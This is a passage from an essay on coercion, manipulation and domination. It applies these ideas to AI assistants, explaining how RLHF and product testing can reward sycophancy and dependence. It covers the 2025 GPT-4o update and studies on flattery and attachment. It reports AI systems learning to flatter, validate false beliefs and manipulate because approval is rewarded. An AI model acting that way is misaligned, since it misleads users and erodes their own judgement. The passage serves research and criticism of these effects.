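Conly thinks that emotional pressure of this kind is dishonourable but within a person's rights, because being vulnerable to one's family is part of having close relationships. Wertheimer calls unjustified anger boorish and part of ordinary life. Patwardhan replies that some emotional pain, such as hearing that one's partner is disappointed, may well be unavoidable in a relationship, but that this doesn't make it acceptable to cause every kind. Patwardhan adds that people could avoid blaming each other unfairly without being constantly on guard, mostly just by thinking before they speak.

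The legal scholar Kimberly Ferzan raises the better objection that it isn't reasonable to give in to a sulk when one could simply put up with it. Patwardhan answers that typical sulking lasts for hours or days, affects the rest of the household and happens repeatedly. Trying to distract the sulker seldom works, leaving the relationship may mean giving up a great deal, and people who harden themselves against a partner's blame lose something too. This reply is convincing for long, habitual sulking but less so for one evening's bad mood, and Patwardhan grants that giving in to a brief sulk may be irrational. Nobody knows how many cases are of each kind, since the evidence that coercive sulking is common is mainly the number of stories people post about it.

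The argument also applies outside sex. In one of Patwardhan's examples, a man's partner lets him paint their office his favourite colour to end his days-long sulk, and this doesn't count as consent either. But an outsider could easily confuse coercion with other kinds of pressure. Suppose a woman goes out with her friends every Thursday. If her boyfriend tells her that he gets lonely on Thursdays, she may feel guilty and stay in, but he hasn't wronged her, and she may simply be kind. If he hardly speaks to her until Sunday whenever she goes, and she gives up her Thursdays to get some peace, he has probably coerced her. But if she had promised to look after the baby on Thursdays so that he could work, he would have a real grievance, and the same silence might be childish without being coercive.

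Patwardhan doesn't think the law should always treat sex induced by sulking as a crime, and thinks sex without consent can be more or less seriously wrong.

### What makes a threat objectionable

Coercers often don't carry out their threats, so we need to explain why the threat itself is wrong. White (2017), in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, imagines that Green tells Brown he will be sorry if he shows up in Malibu again. Brown stays away, and Green never touches him. White argues that the threat is wrong because it makes Brown responsible for ensuring that Green doesn't beat him up. That responsibility is Green's, and she has refused it to get her way.

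This explains why a boss may threaten to fire an employee who doesn't hand in his reports, but may not threaten to slash his tyres, even though the employee would mind losing his job more. It also distinguishes threats from warnings. If a friend tells you that Ralph punches people who mention his nose, you have one more thing to worry about, but your friend hasn't refused any responsibility of her own.

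White can also account for threats to do things that people have a right to do. Suppose a writer threatens to burn the only copy of his book manuscript unless a woman goes on a date with him. He has a right to burn it, but his threat makes her responsible for saving his career. Similarly, a man who says he will stop taking his medication if his girlfriend goes away for the weekend makes her responsible for his health. Wertheimer's test has trouble with such cases because the man wouldn't violate any of her rights by stopping his medication, even though threatening to do so is a nasty way to keep her at home.

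Blackmail works similarly. Red knows that Gold is having an affair, and it may be permissible for him to tell her spouse. If he offers to keep quiet for money, his decision about whether to wreck a marriage depends on whether Gold will pay, rather than on whether her spouse ought to know. If he instead says he will tell her spouse unless she confesses, he may still be acting on reasons that bear on whether her spouse ought to know, and White finds this much less objectionable.

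White's explanation fits sulking well, though he doesn't discuss it. The boyfriend who goes silent until Sunday has made his girlfriend responsible for whether he treats her decently.

### Consent that partly counts

Pressure comes in degrees, so the validity of consent given under pressure may too. On the usual view, consent is either valid and removes the other person's duty, or it is worthless. Dougherty has proposed that consent under minor coercion can be partly valid, making the wrong less serious without removing it. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting under Coercion*, extend this idea to coercion by a third party.

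In one of Bajaj and Tomlin's cases, somebody threatens to smash a woman's vase unless her friend smashes her teapot. She doesn't mind which she loses, and asks the friend to smash the teapot. Bajaj and Tomlin think her consent weakens his duty to leave the teapot alone but doesn't remove it, so he needs a further reason to act. Her request gives him one, because acting on it lets her choose which loss to suffer. If she had only given him permission to smash it, he should have left it alone. In their view, someone who acts on partly valid consent may do the right thing and still wrong the person who consented.

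One objection is that, on this view, a woman under severe threat can never fully release the person she consents to, however much she wants to. Bajaj and Tomlin reply that she gains the option of permitting the act while still insisting that it wrongs her, which may be closer to what she thinks.

Partial validity is also useful for describing mild pressure between partners, where "she agreed" and "he forced her" both seem wrong. If the woman stays in one Thursday because her boyfriend has been grumpy since breakfast, her agreement has some validity, but he can't treat it as if she had freely decided she would rather stay in.

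### Love, power and domination

Loving someone gives them the power to hurt you, which might seem to make every good relationship a threat to autonomy. *Intimacy, Autonomy and (Non) Domination* (Humphries, 2018) uses a couple, Alice and Bryony, to illustrate the problem. Alice has long wanted a certain job, but taking it would end the relationship. Bryony has done nothing wrong, yet Alice faces a painful choice only because of her. If Bryony is equally attached, each seems to dominate the other.

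Humphries replies that being open to pain is different from the vulnerability that matters for domination, which people have when their social relations systematically expose them to unjust interference and they have no effective recourse. Alice suffers because she values two things that she can't have together, and no one could value either without risking this. Her new obligations to Bryony don't make her less autonomous either. A professional musician has duties that an amateur doesn't, and they are part of the life the musician wanted. Partners also settle many details of their obligations between themselves.

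Bryony might still behave badly, for instance by using emotional blackmail, but Alice could object, and leave if that didn't help. Humphries compares her to a worker with a strong union, who can challenge a bullying boss or quit without going hungry. But if Bryony later lives with an abusive partner, and would risk violence or homelessness by leaving, that partner dominates her. Humphries dismisses some counterexamples too easily, by treating any relationship with unjust demands as dysfunctional. But it is still a good test to look at what someone can do about bad treatment and what would happen to her if she left.

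Whether pressure in a relationship is coercion depends partly on the society around the couple. Women in Britain usually have much less recourse against emotional or physical violence than men do. Humphries concludes that even a man devoted to his female partner is in a position of domination over her, rather like a kind slave owner. That seems overstated for a woman with a good salary and friends who would take her in tomorrow, though her partner can't give her that security merely by being nice.

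Lovett (2024), in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, thinks coercion is wrong because it subordinates people through unequal power. A mugger with a gun can make his victim hand over a wallet, jump or dance, and the victim has no such control over him. Lovett doubts that lost autonomy can fully explain why coercion is wrong. A hiker who must burn her banknotes to survive a freezing night has as few decent options as someone facing a mugger, but she is not under anybody's power. And the best candidate for a job may leave the others with few options without wronging them.

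A man who walks past with a gun in his pocket could also rob you, so he seems to have as much power over you as a mugger who has drawn his gun. Lovett answers that power depends partly on what someone must risk to use it. Before the man draws his gun, he would have to risk prison or a victim who shoots back. Once he has drawn it, he has already taken those risks, and giving one more order adds little to them. Lovett also has to explain why it is wrong to mug a mayor, who has far more power than the mugger on any other day. He answers that power at one time doesn't make up for subjection at another. If two Vikings each enslave the other for twenty years, the second enslavement doesn't cancel out the first.

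This account deals with love more simply than Humphries's does. The political philosopher Philip Pettit thinks people are dominated whenever someone has power of the relevant kind over them. Lovett thinks the power must also be unequal. If each partner in a couple would be devastated if the other left, or would follow the other to another country, their power over each other is equal and neither subordinates the other.

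Lovett also considers Ben, a people-pleaser who does almost anything his friends ask. Ben's friends have far more influence over him than he has over them, but Lovett thinks they don't wrong him by having that influence, because they can't stop him from wanting to please them. Lovett's working definition of coercion covers only threats of violence, which he admits is probably too narrow, so it isn't clear what he would say about sulking.

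### Manipulation, exploitation and domination

Influence can be wrong without being coercive, and manipulation is the most familiar example. Lovett describes a car rental agent who sells insurance by describing a crash so vividly that the customer overestimates the risk. The agent influences her choice by giving her an unfitting attitude, a fear out of proportion to the danger. A mugger's coercion instead relies on the victim seeing the situation accurately.

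An insurance agent is trying to make a sale, but a program that picks the next video may not be trying to do anything in that sense. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) argues that the standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, and that one often can't be found when algorithms choose what people see on social media. Graff concludes that manipulation is the wrong concept for these cases. Other philosophers would instead drop the intention requirement.

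Dropping the requirement of intention altogether would make the definition of manipulation too broad. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* gives an example in which another person triggers a sudden desire in Daniel to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. This influence bypasses his rational decision-making, but the other person hasn't manipulated him. The definition therefore still has to exclude accidental influence. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes looking at non-accidental influence, which can include that of recommender systems and generative AI.

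The philosopher Michael Klenk has a more specific proposal, the indifference view. It holds, roughly, that manipulators care whether their influence works but not whether it works by showing people good reasons. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, contrasts this with the view that manipulation consists in exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Indifference also sounds like a state of mind, but a system's function may be able to take its place. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* discusses Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, who said the company knew it was exploiting a weakness in human psychology. Even with that admission, the link between what anyone at Facebook intended and what happened to a particular user is tenuous. It is easier to establish that a recommender system has the function of keeping users engaged.

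Software can become manipulative without anyone planning it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes two ways this can happen. Models learn to imitate human writing, which contains plenty of manipulation, and systems trained to win approval, clicks or watch time may learn to manipulate because it raises their score. When training rewards whatever makes people stay, a model may keep using a phrase because it has that effect. It seems reasonable to call this manipulation if the phrase works by misleading users or playing on a weakness, whatever the developers intended. Klenk (2025) argues that companies can't write suitable requirements for generative AI without a clear concept of manipulation.

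One party exploits another's dependence by using her need for something, or how badly she would miss it, to get more from her than would be fair. This requires no false belief or misplaced fear on her part. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the child's mother sleeps with him. Feinberg called the offer coercive even though the mother understands her situation perfectly. Those who think that only threats coerce have to say that it is wrong for another reason. David Zimmerman would count an offer as coercive only if the person making it also blocks the alternatives, like an employer on an island who pays a pittance and prevents the workers from building boats to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that any coercion in that case lies in preventing the workers from building boats rather than in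 the job offer.

Exploiters must benefit from taking advantage of someone's dependence, but they need not wish anyone harm. A company could exploit its users through software that charges more to those who seem least able to leave, even if no employee ever thought about those users, because the company would still be using the software to profit from their dependence.

*The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling et al., 2024) lists the exploitation of emotional dependence among the risks of relationships with AI assistants. It also lists material dependence without adequate commitment to the user's needs, which is closer to neglect than to exploitation. A firm that encourages people to run their lives through its assistant and then loses interest in the product has let them down, even if it took no unfair advantage of anyone.

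Unchecked power over someone is enough for domination, even without any intention or act. Humphries's test also requires that the person under this power be unable to escape it without intolerable loss. In an example of Pettit's, a slave placates his master so well that he often gets time off, but he is still a slave because his master can end this whenever he likes.

### What this means for AI systems

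Ordinary use of an assistant involves no coercion on any of these accounts, because nobody threatens the user. Software may not be able to coerce by itself, since Kiener reports that almost all theorists think only people or groups of people can coerce. But a company is a group of people, and it could meet Patwardhan's third condition through recklessness if it knew that its product led users to expect wrongful treatment unless they complied, and ignored this.

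A companion app that acts hurt when a user says goodbye resembles a person who sulks, but it mostly fails the fifth condition because giving in is seldom the reasonable choice. A woman can close an app far more easily than she can leave a husband she lives with. Giving in might become reasonable if she were so attached that closing the app felt like abandoning a friend, but even then it isn't obvious that a program can blame her in the sense that Patwardhan's argument requires. A few writers would extend the concept of coercion to design. Researchers in El Paso put mirrors in shopping trolleys to make shoppers conscious of their weight, and one philosopher has argued that the shame this causes obese shoppers could be coercive. An app designed to cause guilt might be coercive in the same way, but manipulation seems a better name for it, since the guilt doesn't fit anything the user has done.

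Domination by the company is a more serious possibility, since it can change or withdraw a companion while the user has no comparable power over the company. Unequal power isn't always objectionable. Lovett thinks that students waive their claim against it when they voluntarily study under a professor, but that the waiver is valid only if they have decent alternatives. Someone trying out an assistant for the first time has many, including not using one. Someone who has confided in the same companion every night for three years may feel that she has none. The company's power over her can therefore become more objectionable as she grows more dependent, even if its conduct never changes. The company also lacks the excuse that Ben's friends had. They couldn't stop him from wanting to please them, but a company can stop its product from encouraging that kind of attachment.

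## What training and product decisions select for when engagement is the goal

A company can make an assistant that encourages dependence without deciding to. Its staff choose what to reward in training and which version to release. If they reward whatever users approve of or come back to, the assistant may develop habits that nobody wanted, such as flattery.

### From comparisons to habits

Suppose the nurse asks an assistant whether to leave nursing. In a directive reply, the assistant tells her to quit and includes a resignation letter. In a questioning reply, it asks what she would miss, mentions that she could try part-time work first, and leaves the decision to her. Developers may show people both replies and ask which they prefer.

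Developers use a large number of such comparisons to train a preference model, which gives every reply a score. A widely used formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that someone prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises a reply's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Developers adjust the preference model until these probabilities fit people's choices as closely as possible. If 60% of raters prefer the directive reply, for example, its score ends up about 0.4 points higher.

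Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually also penalise the assistant for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal outcome of this process, which is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

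The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the assistant starts out giving the nurse each reply half the time. With β at 1, it will give the directive reply 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer it. With β at 5, it will do so 88% of the time. Strong training can therefore make the assistant give one reply most of the time even when raters only mildly prefer it, and the 40% of people who would rather have the questions will seldom get them.

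Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, which they define narrowly as agreeing with a user's false belief. Training makes an assistant more sycophantic if agreeing replies tend to score higher than correcting ones. Correcting replies can score higher on average even when raters usually prefer agreement, because the scores also reflect the size of the majority in each comparison. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the agreeing reply in nine pairings out of ten, but 95% reject it in the tenth because it is so fawning. Correction then has the higher average score, so light training would make the assistant less sycophantic. Training also has little sycophancy to amplify if the assistant almost never agrees with a particular falsehood to begin with.

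Shapira and colleagues tested how often real preference models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions, then generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, publicly available preference models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

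Optimising for approval doesn't always produce flattery, and on most of these questions it did the opposite. But a third is a high share for questions that have a correct answer. Raters can't check the answer to a personal question like "should I leave nursing?", so the share may well be higher for questions of that kind.

### From one chat to a year

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the nurse faces one important decision a month, and at the end of the year she scores each out of ten for how well it turned out by her own standards. With a directive assistant, every decision scores 6. With a questioning assistant, the first scores only 4 because she is out of practice and makes mistakes, but she improves, and each later decision scores half a point more than the one before.

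| Invented measure | Directive assistant | Questioning assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who prefer it after one reply | 60% | 40% |
| Total score of her decisions after three months | 18 | 13.5 |
| Total score after nine months | 54 | 54 |
| Total score after a year | 72 | 81 |
| Conversations about decisions during the year | 40 | 15 |

The questioning assistant takes nine months to catch up with the directive one, so a company that compared them for three months would pick the one that serves the nurse worse. A longer test helps only if the company measures how her decisions turn out. If it counts conversations instead, the directive assistant still scores higher after a year, because she never learns to manage without it.

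The nurse's verdict at the end of the year may not be reliable either. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that research on aligning AI with human goals has usually assumed that people's preferences are stable and form independently of the AI. A long relationship with an assistant can change those preferences. After a year of being told what to do, the nurse may have come to like it and may score her decisions generously. This is a milder version of the problem with the hypnotist's planted approval.

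Different numbers could make the directive assistant win at every horizon, for instance if we suppose that the nurse never improves. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) provide the closest real evidence in *LLMs as Oracles*. They trained models to offer information or questions instead of a decision, an interpretation or a ready-made message. They then asked 198 people to choose between these replies and the original ones. People preferred the less directive reply 46% of the time, but chose it 53.1% of the time when asked which reply would help them develop their own interpretation.

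The shift is statistically significant, but 53.1% is too close to an even split to count as a reversal. These people also made their judgements without using either kind of assistant over time. In the same researchers' tests, a public preference model gave the lowest quality scores to the models that had moved furthest from directive replies. Those models were more likely to ask clarifying questions, which are less helpful in the moment. Developers who trained an assistant to raise scores like these would push it back towards deciding for people.

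### Product tests

Companies also shape an assistant by choosing which version to release. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to some users and compares their responses with everyone else's. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's tests cover thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". OpenAI doesn't specify which patterns, so this doesn't show that the company selects for long sessions.

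Suppose a company has five versions of an assistant and releases the one that brings the most people back the following week. Even if its engineers didn't train any of them to do this, the winner is more likely than the others to have traits that bring people back. If the engineers build the next versions from the winner, those traits can accumulate.

Release decisions probably exert much weaker pressure than training, because each one picks among a handful of versions, while reinforcement learning uses scores for a great many replies. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, in roughly its first year. But product tests can select for effects that someone rating a single reply can't see, such as whether it will keep a user talking until midnight.

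Return visits and session length are also ambiguous. The nurse may talk to the assistant for an hour because she is absorbed or because it has misunderstood her four times. She may come back every day because its advice is good or because she can no longer answer her sister without it. A company that selects for return visits will get some mixture of usefulness and dependence, and it can't tell how much of each without measuring something else.

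### Whether people prefer sycophantic assistants and return to them

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often. The models also sided with the poster 51% of the time on posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

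They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being in a conflict adapted from that forum and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chat, those who talked to the sycophantic version also rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher, or about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

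Participants preferred the sycophantic replies, which seem to have contained worse advice. Those who got sycophantic replies were more certain that they had been right and less willing to make amends. Among those who wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a non-sycophantic reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

The comparison is less fair than it sounds. According to an earlier preprint of the article (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told the sycophantic version in the live chat to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other version to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People could be expected to prefer support to condemnation. The researchers had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

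*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral assistant. In the study, 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled assistants: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged the user's views. When asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This is better evidence that people like sycophancy for its own sake, though 45% of participants chose a different assistant after only three exchanges with each.

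The preference doesn't seem to wear off quickly. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned most participants to one of the same three styles and left the rest without an assistant. People with the sycophantic assistant kept rating their conversations as more helpful than people with the other styles did, and they felt increasingly understood by it. They were still less willing to ask it for advice than to ask friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people with the neutral assistant.

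None of this shows that people return more often when they are free to stay away. Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they would do. Ibrahim and colleagues paid participants to attend, with a bonus for completing all 12 sessions. About 16% of participants with an assistant did not complete them, with no significant difference between the styles, but the payments may have hidden one. A better test would randomly assign ordinary users to assistants and track who returns without being paid, which companies are in a much better position to do than academics.

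### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. According to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By OpenAI's account, its staff could see by Sunday that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

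The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Users who give thumbs ratings are judging replies to their own messages, so someone who believes a falsehood will tend to reward a reply that agrees with it. An independent rater might recognise the error. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on users' thumbs ratings therefore produces more sycophancy than training on ratings from independent raters. They haven't tested this, but it fits what happened to GPT-4o.

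OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, and the company had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". In its first statement, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

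The case shows much of the mechanism in a real product. OpenAI rewarded approval in training, treated users' approval as a reason to launch, and released a more sycophantic assistant. The case doesn't establish how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison with a version trained without those ratings. A few days of use also couldn't reveal much about dependence.

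OpenAI noticed the problem within days and reversed the update, which offers the industry's defenders some reassurance. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. But this version was flagrantly sycophantic. An update that made the assistant only slightly more agreeable would presumably have passed the same checks, and users might never have complained. OpenAI also acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process.

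### What OpenAI says it aims for

In its August 2025 post *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI says its goal "isn't to hold your attention" and that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. Sherwood News' *ChatGPT says maybe you should spend less time on ChatGPT* quotes another line from the post: "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." OpenAI also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

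More relevantly, The Decoder reports that OpenAI planned to stop ChatGPT from giving direct advice on sensitive matters such as breakups, and to have it ask questions that help users decide. If people prefer direct advice in the moment, as Cheng, Lam and colleagues' experiment suggests, OpenAI was giving up some approval for the sake of its users' judgement. A plan is weaker evidence than a change in how the assistant behaves, but a company that cared only about approval would have had little reason to make this one.

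OpenAI makes a more formal commitment in its Model Spec, the published guidelines for how its models should behave. Under the heading "No other objectives", the company says it intends to optimise replies "for user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". Taken at face value, this rules out flattering the nurse to keep her talking. But OpenAI has to judge which time is "non-beneficial", and the nurse's fortieth conversation of the year could look beneficial to everyone involved, including her.

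The August post also says that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. So OpenAI has documented that it rewards users' approval in training, looks at usage patterns before release and treats return visits as a sign of success. It has not said that it trains models directly to increase visits or tries to lengthen sessions.

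Critics often go further and allege that companies tolerate flattery because it keeps people engaged. Cheng and colleagues write in *Science* that developers lack incentives to curb sycophancy because it "encourages adoption and engagement". Their experiments make this plausible, but they measured people's intentions rather than their engagement, and the GPT-4o episode shows that sycophancy can also embarrass a company into removing it. It is easier to show that the incentive exists than that companies knowingly act on it.

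Companion apps are harder to defend in OpenAI's terms. Kirk and colleagues cite a 2023 report that people spent four times as long with Character.AI's companions as with ChatGPT. The two products attract different people for different purposes, so the gap doesn't prove that Character.AI's design was manipulative. But someone who opens a spreadsheet assistant has a task to finish, while someone who opens a companion app may have come for the conversation itself. In that case, a company that judges its app by whether users got what they came for has no reason to let the conversation end.

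### Subscriptions and advertising

The best argument that commercial pressure favours useful assistants is that people pay for them. OpenAI argues that if ChatGPT helps people, they will want it to do more for them and will subscribe. A flat monthly fee also gives a company a reason to avoid pointless conversation, since every extra reply uses computing power and brings in no extra revenue.

Advertising could change how a company profits from heavy use, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each conversation costs the company one cent. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $19.70 after costs if she has 30 conversations and $17 if she has 300. If she pays nothing but advertisers pay two cents per conversation, she brings in 30 cents after costs for 30 conversations and $3 for 300. Heavier use therefore lowers the company's profit under the subscription, provided she would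 keep paying either way, and raises it under advertising.

Companies that charge subscriptions still have an incentive to create dependence. A customer who renews because she can't cope without the assistant pays the same fee as one who renews because it is useful, and she is probably less likely to cancel. A free version without advertisements can create a similar incentive if the company hopes regular users will eventually pay.

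Advertising may make users' deference valuable, as well as their time. If the nurse asks which course to take after leaving nursing, a college would presumably pay more to appear in the answer if she always follows the assistant's advice than if she treats it as a list of options to think over. OpenAI's commitment to put user benefit ahead of revenue would forbid slanting the answer itself, if the company keeps to it. But as OpenAI summarises it, the commitment is about the model's replies, so a company could honour it in every reply and still favour features that lead people to ask more often.

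## How attachment to an AI system grows

The nurse is attached to her assistant if she uses it regularly, feels close to it and minds being without it. Regular use alone isn't enough, since she might consult it every day and feel no more for it than for a weather forecast. Attachment matters to the argument about autonomy because it could keep her using the assistant after it has stopped doing her much good.

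### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking something, which means enjoying it, and wanting it, which means feeling driven to seek it out or keep doing it. The two usually go together. Someone who enjoys a café goes back, but less often if the coffee gets worse. But research on addiction suggests that wanting can persist after liking fades. A gambler may still feel a strong pull towards slot machines though he now gets little pleasure from them.

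Researchers take this separation between wanting and enjoyment as a sign of dependence because enjoyment no longer explains why the gambler carries on. It also resembles Frankfurt's smoker, who hates his own craving. But the separation doesn't prove dependence. A man married for thirty years may feel less excitement around his wife than he once did and miss her more when she is away. His marriage presumably gives him other things, such as being understood. To tell the husband apart from the gambler, researchers have to check whether each gets something of value besides enjoyment.

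### Four weeks with a warmer or colder model

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this separation in two trials with 3,534 British adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people talked to it once and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

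Everyone talked to the same model, Llama-3.1-70B, but the researchers made it warmer for some people and colder for others. As a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a further list of numbers, called a steering vector, on thousands of pairs of replies. One reply in each pair tried to build a relationship with the user, and the other avoided doing so. They then added some multiple of the vector, λ, to the activations partway through the model:

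new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

Each person got one of five values of λ, from −1 to +1. At +1 the model joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the user. At −1 it was cold and formal. Written instructions could have produced similar differences, but users can often persuade a model to abandon them. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through, the steered model hardly changed, while instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

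The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their own lives or British politics, and gave half of them a model that remembered earlier chats. Memory made little difference to most results. The table compares the warm versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0), on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Average gap, warm minus cold | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
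| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | The gap fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | The gap stayed about the same |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.0 | Sadness rose in all groups, slightly faster with warm versions |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | The feeling faded in all groups, slightly faster with warm versions |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

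The warm versions lost most of their advantage in engagingness because people tired of them and grew to like the cold ones. This is evidence for the problem illustrated earlier with the nurse's invented scores, that developers who ask people which assistant they prefer after one chat will overestimate how much those people will enjoy a warm one a month later. The warm versions were still ahead at the end, though, and we can't tell from the trial whether they would have stayed ahead.

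Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at moderate warmth (λ = 0.5), and people liked the warmest version less. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the discomfort that robots can cause when they look almost human.

After a month, people with warm and cold versions didn't differ on measures of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social connection. Chats with the warm versions lifted people's mood slightly more, but this benefit shrank over time. People who had discussed their own lives had very slightly worse emotional health than those who had argued about politics. A comparison with the single-chat group suggests that talking about politics helped people somewhat and talking about their feelings had no effect, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the two trials.

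These people came from the general population, so the average could hide a benefit to the very lonely, or harm to them.

### How many people wanted it more and liked it less

Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month. Both rose for 45.2% of people and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the AI more but want it less. The remaining 23.0% came to want it more but like it less, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependence is forming.

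To estimate how much the warm versions contributed, they used a measure from epidemiology called the number needed to harm. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one extra person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

The number needed to harm is how many people must be exposed, on average, for one more to be harmed. If 10% of patients taking a drug get a headache and 5% would have had one anyway, the number is 1 / 0.05, or 20. It was 23 for the warm versions compared with the cold ones, and also 23 for personal conversations compared with political ones. For people who had both a warm version and personal conversations, compared with people who had neither, it was 11.

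A number needed to harm of 23 means a difference of about four percentage points. Kirk and colleagues' figures imply that roughly 25% of people with a warm version showed the worrying pattern, against 21% with a cold one. So most people who showed it with a warm version would probably have shown it with a cold one too. The nine-point difference for warm, personal conversations is more troubling, because those are the conversations people have with companion apps.

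The 23.0% is also less alarming than it looks. It includes everyone whose wanting rose and liking fell by any amount, so someone whose liking barely fell counts the same as someone whose liking fell sharply. Wanting rose for about 68% of people and liking fell for about 41%. If the two trends were independent, about 28% of people would have shown both (0.68 × 0.41). The actual share was lower, so liking and wanting tended to move together, as they normally do.

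### Whether people really wanted it

"Wanting" in this analysis meant agreeing with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This is a doubtful measure, because people can feel sad at the end of a holiday or a good novel without craving another one. The sadness also rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI. Some may have been sad to finish a paid study that 93% of participants said they had enjoyed.

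That can't explain why people with warm versions were sadder than people with cold ones, because the versions were assigned at random. But the difference between the groups widened only slightly over the month, and the change was barely statistically significant. The trial gives good evidence that a warm manner makes people mind parting from an AI, but much weaker evidence that this feeling keeps growing.

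Kirk and colleagues also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end of the study, they told people that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so people who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. About 44% said goodbye. But on average, people with warm versions were not significantly more likely to do so than people with cold ones. The rate was highest for moderately warm versions, and also fairly high for the coldest one. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse about the AI afterwards.

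The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single chat. This fits the idea that attachment grows with exposure, though the two groups came from separate trials. The difference may also reflect politeness, since most of us would feel ruder leaving someone we know without a goodbye than leaving a stranger.

The best evidence of wanting is probably that people who used warm versions of the AI said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single chat had no such effect a month later. People who discussed their own lives also relied on the AI more than those who discussed politics, and the difference grew from 7 points to 10 over the month. The researchers measured reliance partly by asking whether people wished they could talk to the AI between sessions, which is much closer to wanting than sadness is. But all of this is self-reported, and the researchers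 paid participants to come back every weekday, so their return doesn't show that they wanted the AI enough to come back unpaid.

### Warmer models on the market

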